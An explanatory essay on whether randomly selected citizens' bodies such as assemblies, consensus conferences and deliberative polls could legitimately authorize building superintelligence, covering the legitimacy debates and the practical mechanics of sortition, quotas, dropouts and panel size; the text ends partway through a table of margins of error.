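# Citizens' assemblies and consensus conferences as bodies that could authorize superintelligence

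## What citizens' assemblies are and why they come up for superintelligence

A citizens' assembly is a group of roughly 50 to 200 people, chosen largely by lottery, who spend several weekends studying a public question, debating it and voting on recommendations. Governments in Canada, Ireland and France have convened assemblies on electoral reform, abortion and climate policy. Assemblies now come up in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, because some people want it prohibited until the public agrees to it, and that would require a way to find out whether the public agrees.

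The best-known form of that demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and kept under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures.

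The Statement doesn't specify how to establish the buy-in, including who would ask the public, in which countries, with what question, and what share of support would count as strong. The institute's press release, by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives no method either, and it loosens the definition of superintelligence from "essentially all" cognitive tasks to "most". It does include a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present course of unregulated development.

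The 64% combines two groups. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of US adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would accept it once someone confirmed it was safe and controllable. If the first group never changed their minds, US support could not exceed 70%, whatever scientists concluded. It is unclear whether 70% would count as "strong" support.

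Critics noticed the vagueness immediately. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the AI blogger Zvi, records an exchange about it. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the prohibition would be much less pleasant to sign than the Statement. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His reply is a fair defence of a petition, but it is less help to whoever must eventually decide whether the conditions have been met.

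*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes further than the Statement's signatories by drafting a treaty. The United States and China would control its governing council at first, and few parties would have the power to change its terms. The halt would last until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. This corresponds to the Statement's safety condition, but the treaty's stated aim does not include public approval.

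"Buy-in" is also ambiguous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement, remembered hearing at OpenAI that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level), since otherwise people would be angry and stop the company from building it. A good advertising campaign could produce that kind of buy-in. The stricter reading is authorization, in which a body that is able to refuse gives someone permission to do what they would otherwise have no right to do.

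### Ways of asking the public

A randomly selected body is one candidate for that job, and the obvious alternatives are opinion polls, referendums and parliaments. Polls are quick, but respondents have little reason to study the subject first, so the results reflect what the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes as "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". A referendum lets every voter take part, but Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argued in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* that voters deciding a referendum deliberate far less than legislators do. Parliaments can make law, but Fishkin and Luskin suspected that primaries, campaigns and poll results had reduced legislators' deliberation too.

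Political scientists use the term mini-public for a small group of citizens, chosen largely by lot, that learns about an issue, discusses it and gives a judgment. Its members get the time and information that poll respondents and most voters lack, and they don't face re-election. However, very few citizens take part, nobody elected those who do, and they usually have no legal power.

The time and information can make a large difference. In August 2011 the Stanford group brought South Koreans together to discuss unification with the North. Beforehand, 53% of them agreed that South Korea should possess nuclear weapons. Afterwards, 34% did. An ordinary poll would have recorded only the first figure. The drop doesn't prove that the later answer was wiser, but it does show that public opinion can depend heavily on whether people are asked before or after they deliberate.

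Few advocates of mini-publics have wanted them to replace the other methods. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, described two of the older formats as complements to existing democratic decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, says in *Taking action to achieve meaningful citizen participation* that when a question is irreversible and affects everyone, all citizens must be able to take part through several channels if they choose to. Whether to authorize superintelligence is that kind of question, so a mini-public alone would not meet the requirement, however well it worked.

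The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 such processes in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected members in total. Of the 148 most recent, 103 were local or regional. Asking an assembly to authorize a technology that could affect the whole world would be a much bigger request, though the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) has already proposed a global assembly for a similar purpose in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*.

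### One assembly from start to finish

An assembly starts with a public authority that has a question and is willing to hear an answer it may not like. *Before the Assembly*, a guide for organisers from the non-profit DemocracyNext, advises the authority to commit publicly to responding, decide at the start who will respond, and hire a separate organisation to run the event. Getting that commitment and designing the process takes at least two months, and the lottery that selects members can take another two.

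Organisers choose an assembly's members by lottery, a method called sortition, in two rounds. They first send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to people chosen at random, ideally signed by a president, minister or other senior figure. Only the minority who reply that they are willing to serve enter the second draw. This draw uses stratified selection, which makes the panel match the population on traits such as gender, age, region and education. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to let assemblies consent to the use of personal data, puts the usual size at 30 to 200 members. Politicians and people with a professional or personal stake in the matter cannot serve.

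In the learning phase that follows, a group of specialists with differing views assembles an information kit and a list of speakers. Experts, campaigners and people affected by the issue appear in person, and the members question them. Members can usually ask for another witness or paper if they think something is missing. Organisers spread the meetings over months partly because they need time to find what members have asked for, as Česnulaitytė explains in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a survey of the formats for the OECD. Many assemblies also take written submissions from the public.

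Between these sessions, members talk in small groups, which suit people who would never speak up in front of a hundred others. Each group has a trained facilitator, who is there to stop talkative members from taking over but not to steer the argument. Organisers may plan the seating so that people with different backgrounds and opinions share a table. The groups report back to the full assembly, and discussion alternates between the two.

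Then the members draft recommendations in their own words and vote on them. A simple majority is the most common rule, although Kyi and colleagues note that organisers often forward only the proposals that more than 75% of members support. A minority report may record the losing views. Whether to permit building superintelligence would be closer to a yes-or-no question than most that assemblies have handled. For citizens' juries, a related format, the methods manual from UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, recommends that a jury with a yes-or-no question also publish how it ranked the options and how it voted on each proposal, because sponsors often find that record more useful than the answer alone.

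The report goes to the authority and the public. In the sequence laid out in the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox*, the authority then replies to every recommendation and gives its reasons. It can generally say no, which makes the verdict advisory rather than binding, since the authority would have to carry out a binding verdict.

The assemblies in Česnulaitytė's survey took an average of 47 weeks from first meeting to last. Counting preparation time, a government should expect to wait well over a year for an answer.

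### Three formats

The consensus conference is the smallest of the three most relevant formats and has the longest record on new technology. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised on the effects of technology, developed it in 1987. In the UNU-CRIS manual's version, a lay panel of 12 to 15 people meets for two study weekends, writes its own questions and picks the experts it wants to hear. It then questions them for two days in front of an audience and the press. The panel writes its report in private, often into the early hours, and reads it out the next morning. The experts may correct only factual errors.

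The panel in a consensus conference aims to write a text that all its members can support. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the format, distinguishes this kind of consensus from a majority vote or a negotiated deal. Seeking consensus limits the panel's size, and the British participation charity Involve warns in its guide *Consensus Conference* that a panel of 10 to 20 cannot be a statistically representative sample. Panels have not always been chosen by lottery, either. In the procedure that the Context Institute described, the Danish board advertised in newspapers for volunteers and chose about 15 of them.

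A deliberative poll is nearly the reverse. Participants write no joint text and don't try to reach agreement. James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and the Stanford group counts more than 150 such polls since. Researchers survey a random sample, invite its members to a weekend of balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to competing experts, and then repeat the survey. Elliott (2005), in *Participatory Methods Toolkit*, explains that participants complete the second survey before the closing session so that social pressure is less likely to affect their answers. The poll measures considered opinion, which is what people think after they have had information, time and discussion. That fits the Statement's language of buy-in rather well. But a percentage authorizes nothing by itself, and someone else would have to decide in advance what percentage counts as approval.

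A citizens' assembly has fewer members than a typical deliberative poll and meets for far longer. It is also expensive. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* puts the cost in Britain at £150,000 to £750,000. Irish assemblies since 2016 have each cost the prime minister's department between about €0.66 million and €2.05 million, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). Another department paid some of the staff for the two cheapest.

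| Format | Average size | Average length | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 people | 4 days over 2 weeks | A report the panel agrees on | "High" (Involve) |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations, with votes | £150,000–£750,000 in Britain (Involve); up to €2.05 million in Ireland (Oireachtas) |
| Deliberative poll | 226 people | 1.6 days in one sitting | Survey results before and after, no agreed text | A few hundred thousand to over a million dollars in 2005 (Elliott) |

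The sizes and lengths come from Česnulaitytė's small sample of 19 consensus conferences, 14 deliberative polls and six citizens' assemblies, all commissioned by public authorities. Her figure of four days for a consensus conference also looks low compared with the UNU-CRIS schedule, which takes about seven days over two months. She reclassified five events billed as citizens' assemblies, three of them British, as citizens' juries, which are shorter. This loose labelling may partly explain why British assemblies appear to cost so much less than Irish ones.

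### Four tests

Whichever format a government chose, a few dozen or a few hundred people would answer on behalf of a population that had not picked them. Four tests help judge whether their answer could count as the public's.

A citizens' assembly may be unrepresentative even if the second lottery matches the panel to the census. That lottery draws only on people who answered the invitation letter, and they may differ from those who didn't in ways that no census records, including how they feel about AI.

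An assembly's judgment may not be entirely its own. Its members are deliberately chosen to be people who start out knowing little about the subject, so they depend on whoever worded the question, wrote the information kit and chose the witnesses. A neutral briefing on superintelligence may be very hard to write, because experts disagree about whether it would kill everyone.

A citizens' assembly can withhold authorization for superintelligence only if its verdict has effect. If an authority replies politely to a refusal and then goes ahead, it has only consulted the assembly.

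The Stanford group presents the result of a deliberative poll as the conclusions the public "would reach" with more information and engagement. The actual public hasn't reached those conclusions, so people who didn't take part may not accept an assembly's approval. They may see it as the decision of a hundred strangers who spent some weekends with experts.

At least under the Statement's terms, all four tests matter more when a panel approves superintelligence than when it rejects it. If a prohibition is already in force, it stays in force when a panel fails one of the tests.

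## Whether a randomly selected body can consent for everyone else

Suppose an assembly of 100 people votes 62 to 38 to let a company build superintelligence. Anyone who concludes that the public has consented relies on three separate claims: that the panel resembles the public, that its verdict shows what the public would think with the same information and time, and that the panel has the right to decide for the public. Evidence for the first two claims does not establish the third, though people often present it as if it did.

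A good opinion poll also resembles the public, within sampling error, but nobody thinks its thousand respondents could pass a law. Knowing what people would agree to is different from having their agreement. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. Surgeons act on such a guess when a patient is unconscious, but a government can ask its public, for instance in a referendum. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Landemore considers whether AI could simulate or predict the result of a deliberation that included everyone. She thinks the benefits might outweigh the concerns about legitimacy "up to a point". But if an accurate prediction amounted to consent, the simulation could replace the assembly too.

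The philosopher Cristina Lafont has argued that a panel can't gain a right to rule by combining its resemblance to the public with its members' learning and discussion. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont 2017) calls the first the "mirror" and the second the "filter". If the filter justifies giving a panel power because informed people decide better, it is unclear why the panel should resemble the public. Experts might decide better still, and so might a panel that included some foreigners or excluded anyone likely to be biased, as courts do when they select a jury. It is also unclear why the uninformed majority should keep its vote in elections.

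The problem with justifying the assembly as a mirror of the public is that its members, though ordinary people and probably without hidden agendas, don't all share any one citizen's values. In the imaginary vote above, 38 members voted no after hearing the same evidence as the 62 who voted yes. A citizen who wasn't there can't know how she would have voted. Taken at face value, the result means that nearly two in five citizens would still have voted no after the full process.

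Deliberation also makes the participants' views less representative of the public's. The South Koreans who deliberated about unification became much less supportive of nuclear weapons, so they presumably no longer matched the country on that subject. Changing views through deliberation is the reason to hold such an event, but Lafont thinks it would be "usurpation" for the participants to then speak as the people.

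### The case for giving a panel power

Supporters start from the limit on how many people can really deliberate together, which Landemore puts somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred. Beyond that, a smaller group has to deliberate for the rest, and at present that group is usually a parliament. Most people therefore already have no part in the deliberation behind their laws, and the open question is how to choose the few who do.

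Hélène Landemore's "open democracy" combines rule by citizens chosen by lottery with crowdsourcing, according to a magazine profile reposted by newDemocracy, *The political scientist Hélène Landemore asks, If government is for the people*. People serve for a fixed period and then return to their normal lives. The lottery appeals as a form of political equality because everyone has the same chance of serving. Elections favour candidates who stand out, which usually takes money, fame or a well-known family. *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (Landa and Pevnick, 2020) sets out this argument before attacking it, and repeats 2014 figures that nearly half the members of the United States Congress were worth more than a million dollars and more than half were lawyers or bankers.

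Those figures come from Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, who wants to go further and replace elections with a system he calls lottocracy. According to the summary in Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), he thinks modern policy is too complex for voters to hold politicians to account for it, and that powerful interests can easily capture elections and gain a lot by doing so. Legislators chosen by lot would owe nothing to donors, which would be an advantage in a decision about superintelligence because a few companies would have an enormous stake in it.

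However, donations are only one way to influence a decision. Boston Review's review of *Lottocracy* points out that control of the media shapes what voters believe and would also shape what future panel members believe. Guerrero hopes that members will shed such influence during the learning phase, but that depends heavily on the briefing they receive.

The argument from equal chances is also weaker for a single decision than for a whole system of government. In a country with 50 million adults, a 100-member assembly gives each adult a one in 500,000 chance of a seat. Even 1,000 such assemblies over a lifetime would raise the chance only to about one in 500. One of the systems Landemore describes has many panels in rotation, so people who miss one draw can hope for another. Later panels in that system can also correct earlier ones, but they might be unable to correct a decision to approve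 superintelligence.

### Deference and accountability

Lafont objects mainly to the panel's relationship with other citizens. They didn't choose its members, can't remove them and have no formal influence over what the panel discusses. They can only go along with the result. In remarks reproduced in Equality by Lot's *Lafont argues that normal people cannot be trusted with power* (2024), she calls this "blind deference" and says that it is "quintessentially a non-democratic relationship of political inequality". The blog favours sortition, and its title is unfair to her, because her objection doesn't depend on how capable the panel's members are.

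Lafont thinks law is legitimate only when citizens govern themselves, which requires that they can endorse the laws they live under for reasons they can accept. Even a wise decision fails this standard if it has convinced nobody outside the assembly. Her example is the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal for a commission, including ordinary citizens, to oversee criminal sentencing so that politicians couldn't exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont answers that Europe doesn't need a commission to keep the death penalty out, because most Europeans have firmly made up their minds against it. When only the panel has learned about an issue, the issue stays open to manipulation and backlash. An assembly's approval of superintelligence would be vulnerable in the same way if most people still believed what they did before it met.

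Landa and Pevnick, two political scientists at New York University, also object to deference, but they are more concerned with incentives. Legislators who want to be re-elected have a reason to use their power in ways their voters will like, but panel members have power without that reason. A company could become known for giving well-paid jobs to former members who had voted the right way, without making anyone an explicit offer. Shorter terms would give companies less time to build such relationships, but would leave members more dependent on the officials who brief them. Some historical systems punished members for bad decisions. Landa and Pevnick expect that this would deter many people from serving, and that those who still agreed would be unusually bold or ambitious, whatever their age or income.

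They concede that the comparison is theoretical, because no lottocracy exists to study. They add that the good conduct of panels so far is weak evidence of how panels with power would behave. Deliberative polls bind nobody, so there is little point in corrupting one. British Columbia's assembly on its voting system had more power, but its subject had no obvious winners and losers in advance. A panel that could permit superintelligence would have power over a subject with obvious winners and losers.

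Elections would offer less protection here than usual, though. Voters can replace a legislator who supported a bad tax with one who will repeal it, but replacing a legislator who had approved an uncontrollable superintelligence wouldn't help them. The prospect of losing office would still give legislators some reason to be careful beforehand, a reason panel members would lack. So the comparison still favours the legislature, but by less than it would for an ordinary law.

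### Trusting a panel without obeying it

One reply to Lafont is that everyone defers to others nearly all the time. MacKenzie and Warren (2012), in *Deliberative Systems*, argue that time and attention are so scarce that even the most active citizen ignores most of the decisions that affect her. The useful question is therefore whether she has good grounds for leaving a particular decision to others. She does if they are competent and have reason to act in her interests. Staying out because she is ignorant or has given up is a worse kind of passivity.

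Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, add that deciding to trust someone is itself a judgment that people can make well or badly. Licences and professional rules make it fairly easy to judge whether to trust a doctor, but citizens have much less to go on in contested politics. Warren and Gastil think mini-publics could help by serving as "trusted information proxies", sources that people can rely on when they don't have time to study an issue themselves. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review works roughly like this. A randomly selected panel studies a ballot proposal and publishes its assessment, which voters can use or ignore.

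Ballange (2024) sets stricter conditions for that trust. The panel's deliberations must have been open to the public throughout, and its members must be able to justify the outcome to people who didn't take part. Organisers must also protect the members from undue influence by special interests. These conditions would let outsiders check what they were deferring to, though outsiders would still have no vote on the result.

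Lafont can accept most of this. She wants minorities to use panels to challenge majority opinion, and she wants panels to alert people to decisions they haven't noticed. One of her examples is gene editing, which may permanently alter the human genome while most people remain unaware of what is at stake. Landemore finds Lafont's own remedy unconvincing. Lafont models public deliberation on the right of ordinary citizens to take their grievances to a body like the US Supreme Court, but Landemore says a few appointees do the actual deliberating there.

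MacKenzie and Warren's argument supports using a panel to inform a decision about superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the panel may make the decision. In Oregon, the voters still decide. Similarly, if an assembly published its judgment on superintelligence and a parliament or referendum then acted on it, the authorization would come from the parliament or the voters. Landa and Pevnick would prefer this arrangement. They want citizens to treat a panel's verdict as useful but fallible information, because the more automatically people follow a panel, the more others stand to gain by capturing it.

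A panel could still acquire the right to decide if someone who already had that right handed it over. A jury can convict a defendant because the law gives it that power, and its members' resemblance to the population wouldn't be enough. In another chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, the philosopher James Bohman uses the jury to show how a few citizens can decide on behalf of the rest, and treats the authority to make binding decisions as something a citizens' body must be given. Lafont also leaves room for a narrow exception for panels that share power with institutions, such as courts, whose decisions citizens don't ratify anyway.

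A parliament or a referendum could, in principle, authorize an assembly in advance to decide on superintelligence. The assembly's authority would then rest on that vote, and the lottery would only fill the seats. But a country can hand over only the authority it has, and people in every other country would be exposed to the same risk.

### Consent assemblies for personal data

Kyi and colleagues have worked out how collective consent might operate for personal data. Under collective consent, one body gives permission for a whole population, instead of each person giving it separately. They propose it because individual consent works badly here. Few people read the notices that ask for it. Often nobody can ask everyone concerned, since a photograph uploaded years ago may show people who never had an account. The harms are also shared, because a DNA sample reveals facts about the donor's relatives.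 A woman who refuses to give a sample has protected little if her brother gives one.

Under their proposal, a regulator could request consent for a practice across a whole industry, or a company could request it for its own plans. The written request would explain what the applicant wanted to do with the data, why, and what the effects might be. A neutral organiser, perhaps the national data protection authority, would run the assembly. Companies could send someone to argue their case.

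The members could accept the request, reject it or accept it with conditions. For example, they might allow only certain companies to collect the data or limit how long anyone could keep it. Ideally they would negotiate these terms with the applicant. After a rejection, the applicant would have to submit a revised proposal to another assembly. New members would also meet whenever the technology or the law changed. A regulator or company that didn't follow a verdict would have to explain why, and the organisers could consider running the assembly again.

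This design is only a proposal, which Kyi and colleagues illustrate with two hypothetical cases. In one, the assembly lets websites collect usage data to improve the sites, but not to run online experiments on users or create addictive designs. In the other, a start-up wants to buy people's uploaded images to train generative AI, and the assembly refuses because the uploaders couldn't have foreseen that use.

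The argument against relying on individual consent applies even more strongly to superintelligence. Nobody could obtain informed permission from every person on Earth, and anyone who refused would still be exposed to the risk. If each refusal counted as a veto, a single person could stop the project forever. Any permission would therefore have to come from a collective procedure.

But the data proposal protects people who disagree in ways that a decision about superintelligence could not. Kyi and colleagues want individuals to be able to opt out of the assembly's decision, and they acknowledge that collective consent could otherwise erode individual choice. To fit European data law, they suggest that assemblies might set defaults that each person could accept or change. Nobody could opt out of living in a world with superintelligence. Without an opt-out, the panel's "consent" binds people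 against their will, which is much closer to making a law and requires the same kind of authority.

Consent assemblies have been compared to trade unions and elected governments, in which people already let others decide for them. Both comparisons are a little generous to the assemblies, because union members and voters usually choose their representatives and can replace them.

People can also revoke consent to data use, and Kyi and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum report that treats this ability as part of having a real choice. If a superintelligence escaped human control, a panel that regretted its approval could not withdraw it. Conditions on the approval would also be harder to enforce. A regulator can act against a company that keeps data for too long, but a condition that inspectors could check only after someone had built a superintelligence might be worthless. The panel would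 have to concentrate on what the developer must demonstrate before building it.

### Blocking and permitting

Refusing permission seems to require less authority than granting it. Permission exposes everyone to a risk that the developer otherwise had no right to impose, while a refusal leaves people roughly where they were. Many existing rules let someone block a decision without letting them make it alone. Where a jury must be unanimous, one juror can prevent a conviction but can't secure one. Bohman discusses a proposal by the political theorist Dennis Thompson for a "tribune" who would speak for people outside a country and for future generations, and who could veto policies that ignored their interests. Both groups would have a great deal at stake in a decision about superintelligence but no seat on a national panel.

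Some designs for lottery-based chambers give them mainly the power to block. In a scheme by John McCormick that Landa and Pevnick describe, randomly selected citizens serving for a year could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. Alex Zakaras would let a similar chamber vote down any bill from the elected legislature but not amend it. Vetoing requires less of members than writing policy does, and a body with less power should attract less lobbying.

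Landa and Pevnick reply that vetoes like McCormick's are easy to get around. A legislature could split one large law into many small ones and lose only one of them. An AI developer could similarly request a series of modest increases in capability. Lobbyists would still target a panel that could only say no if its refusal could stop the most valuable project in the industry.

If development goes ahead unless the panel objects, the power to refuse is effectively the power to permit, and it needs the same authority. The panel needs less authority only if its approval is one of several requirements, for example if a parliament must also agree.

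Refusing may also harm people. If superintelligence would have led to cures for diseases, some patients will die because a panel said no, and they are entitled to ask who gave it the right. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off even for data, since refusing to share it can make a service less accurate. A panel that still refused after someone had confirmed that superintelligence was safe would also be overruling the third of Americans who would accept it on that condition. Where no prohibition exists yet, a refusal changes the status quo by taking away a freedom that developers had.

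These costs weaken the asymmetry but don't remove it, because a later panel can reverse a refusal but might be unable to reverse an approval. However, deaths caused by delay are just as irreversible, and they add up over time. A one-year block therefore needs much less authority than an approval does, while a permanent block probably needs about as much.

Temporary blocks also have a weakness, because the developer can keep asking. If each new panel had a 20% chance of approving, independently of the others, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one of five would approve. Real panels drawn from the same public would tend to agree, which would lower that figure, but repeated requests would still favour the developer. Requiring two panels in a row to approve would cut the chance for any given pair to 4% on the same assumptions, but would mean a longer wait if the technology turned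 out to be safe.

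## How members are chosen and how many are needed

Nearly everyone who is invited to join an assembly declines. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) examined 343 mini-publics that had a usable acceptance rate in an OECD database. The median rate was 4%, and 90% of the rates were below 11%. At 4%, organisers would get 400 volunteers from 10,000 invitations, or 1,200 from 30,000, and might then select 100 of them.

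These rates are only roughly comparable. Organisers of Britain's 2017 assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 then agreed to enter the draw. The acceptance rate is either 55% or 23%, depending on which step counts as accepting.

The address list can also leave people out. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who surveyed deliberative processes for the OECD in 2020, warn that some databases omit residents who aren't citizens, have no permanent address or haven't registered to vote. They found that 59% of processes used the two-stage lottery. In another 22%, including the Irish assemblies, organisers usually hired a polling company to recruit a matching sample directly.

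For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households containing about 60,000 eligible people, and 1,727 of them (2.9%) volunteered for 110 seats. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared these volunteers with a national survey. Volunteering rates were higher among people who were highly educated, older, urban, male or from an ethnic minority, and education had the largest effect. Lisbon's assembly didn't correct for such differences, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that its members skewed towards people with white-collar jobs and more formal education.

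Spada and Peixoto cite research by Vincent Jacquet, who found that some people refuse to take part because they have scheduling conflicts or dislike public meetings, while others feel alienated from politics or think the panel will change nothing. Payment seems to attract more young and poorer people. Compulsory service might also help, but juries in the United States are compulsory and still lean towards white, older and more educated people.

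### The second draw

A simple lottery among the volunteers would reproduce the skew in who volunteers, so organisers stratify the second draw by setting quotas. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example. Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of being chosen. Suppose that half the country has a degree, and that eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for four seats. Each group gets two seats, so both non-graduates are certain to be chosen, while each graduate has a one in four chance.

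Some of the inequality in volunteers' chances of selection is avoidable. Older software filled the seats one at a time, picking at random among volunteers whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel but did not control each person's chance of being on it. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, replaced this method with an algorithm called LEXIMIN. It uses only panels that meet every quota and makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then raises the second-lowest as far as it can, and so on.

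There are far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few valid ones and calculates the fairest way to divide the probability of selection among them. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the result fairer, adds it and recalculates. When no other panel would help, it picks one from the collection at random, using the calculated probabilities.

Flanigan and colleagues tested both methods on data from ten real panels. In one, 825 people volunteered for 75 seats, so the average chance of being selected was 9.1%. The older software gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.4%. For nine of the ten panels, the older software almost never chose some volunteers, typically those who belonged to several over-represented groups at once.

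LEXIMIN is fair to people who have volunteered, but not necessarily to the population. The 2020 method by Flanigan and colleagues also tries to correct for some people being more likely to volunteer than others. It estimates how likely each volunteer was to come forward and sets their chance in the second draw in inverse proportion. Someone from a group that volunteers at 1% would get about four times the chance of someone from a group that volunteers at 4%. In simulations based on the climate assembly, this gave everyone nearly the same overall chance of a seat. However, the method can correct only for traits that organisers have measured.

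Outsiders also need to be able to check the draw, especially since a recruiter for an Irish assembly once filled seats from his own contacts. For a panel in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew three digits live from lottery machines. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that her chance was 4.7%. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes a rule that makes the draw as random as the quotas allow. Without further constraints, every panel that meets the quotas is then equally likely, as if the organisers had repeated a simple lottery until the result met them. Volunteers' chances are somewhat less equal under this rule, but organisers make fewer choices that critics could suspect.

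### What matching on age and education misses

Quotas for age or education fix how many people from each group sit on the panel, but not which people from the group volunteer. Suppose half of a country is worried about superintelligence, and 6% of worried people accept an invitation but only 2% of the others do. Of 10,000 people invited, 300 worried people and 100 others volunteer, so the pool is 75% worried. If the same is true within every age group, region and level of education, a 100-person panel can match the census on all three and still start with about 75 worried members.

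The bias could also run the other way, if people who enjoy using AI are more willing to spend weekends discussing it. Trust might matter as much as interest, because people who think that governments and AI companies have already made up their minds have little reason to attend. Without them, the panel would miss a kind of scepticism that it ought to hear.

Evidence from France suggests that the problem is real but not always large. The French climate convention of 2019–20 selected members by demographic traits alone. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues judged it broadly representative in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* (2021), although its members seem to have started out somewhat more favourable to climate policies than the public. Apouey, Douenne and Laslier found in *The Convention members' opinions on climate measures* (2025) that the demographic mix did bring some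 variety of opinion. No comparable evidence exists for a panel on superintelligence, and people's willingness to discuss AI may be more or less closely tied to their views than it was for climate.

Organisers can add a quota for attitudes. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change, and Toronto's climate panel asked whether they agreed that everyone needed to reduce their emissions. If a 100-member panel based its quotas on the American poll described earlier, about 30 seats would go to people who want superintelligence never to be developed and five to people who support unregulated development.

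The main practical difficulty is finding enough volunteers with the rarer attitudes. Only four of the 1,727 volunteers for the climate assembly were "not at all concerned" about climate change, although a proportional share for that group would have been 6.5 seats. Even if all four had served, the group would have been underrepresented, and the organisers could not have chosen among its members. Flanigan and colleagues concluded that the organisers should have sent many more invitations.

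Volunteers can also lie about their views to improve their chances of selection. In an example from *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023), 18% of the population but only 5% of the volunteers are "not very concerned" about climate change. With 1,000 volunteers and 100 seats, about 18 seats go to those 50 people, who each have a 36% chance on average. The other 950 have a chance of about 9%. A campaigner could roughly quadruple her chance by claiming to be "not very concerned", and nobody could prove that she had lied. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses having the algorithm make the highest selection probability as low as possible, which limits the reward for lying but can't remove it while the quota is in place.

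Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė add a political objection: authorities who "correct the balance" of opinion may look as if they are arranging the result. They think demographic quotas provide enough diversity, but accept that a controversial subject may need an attitude quota for credibility. Superintelligence probably needs one, because a close yes-or-no verdict could depend heavily on members' initial views. Organisers should publish the attitude question and the quota so that outsiders can check the selection, even though keeping the question secret could discourage lying. They should also put the same question to a separate sample of the public to show how far the volunteers differed.

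### Members who drop out

A balanced panel can become unrepresentative before the first meeting if some groups drop out more than others. In *Alternates, Assemble!*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) compared dropout rates across three assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada, and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. They suggest that people with less money find it harder to cope with illness, a shift change or childcare that falls through.

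Organisers usually keep alternates ready, and must choose them before they know who will leave. Some select a complete second panel. Others recruit extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate 300 sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average.

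They tested the method on the three American panels. In simulations that assumed the estimated chances of dropping out were correct, having half as many alternates as panel members was enough to match the results of picking replacements from all the remaining volunteers after seeing who had left. The results were less clear for the dropouts that actually occurred. The full method did best on one panel, but a simpler version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave did better on the other two, although only one person had dropped out of one of them. Both versions generally beat the existing methods.

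Poor records probably explain part of this. Most of the 25 assemblies recorded different traits, so Assos and colleagues could use only seven assemblies to estimate dropout rates. The method also chooses alternates without a lottery, which could favour some volunteers over others and give people another reason to misreport their traits. The method deals mainly with people who leave before the assembly starts. In an assembly that lasts 47 weeks, some members will leave halfway through, and their replacements will have missed much of the briefing.

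### How many members

With a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of the population that holds an opinion and n is the number of people in the sample. The margin is largest when opinion is evenly divided, so p = 0.5 is the cautious choice. For 100 people it comes to about 10 percentage points. If exactly half the country favoured permitting superintelligence, about 95 in every 100 such panels would start with between 40 and 60 supporters. In a closely divided country, a small panel could easily start with its majority on the wrong side.

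If a group makes up a share q of the population, each random pick misses it with probability 1 − q, so an assembly of n randomly picked members will include no one from the group with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Members | Margin of error at p = 0.5 | Chance that a 5% group is absent | Chance that a 1% group is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 points | 46% | 86% |
| 40 | 15 points | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | 10 points | 0.6% | 37% |
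| 150 | 8 points | 0.05% | 22% |
| 500 | 4.4 points | Almost 0% | 0.7% |

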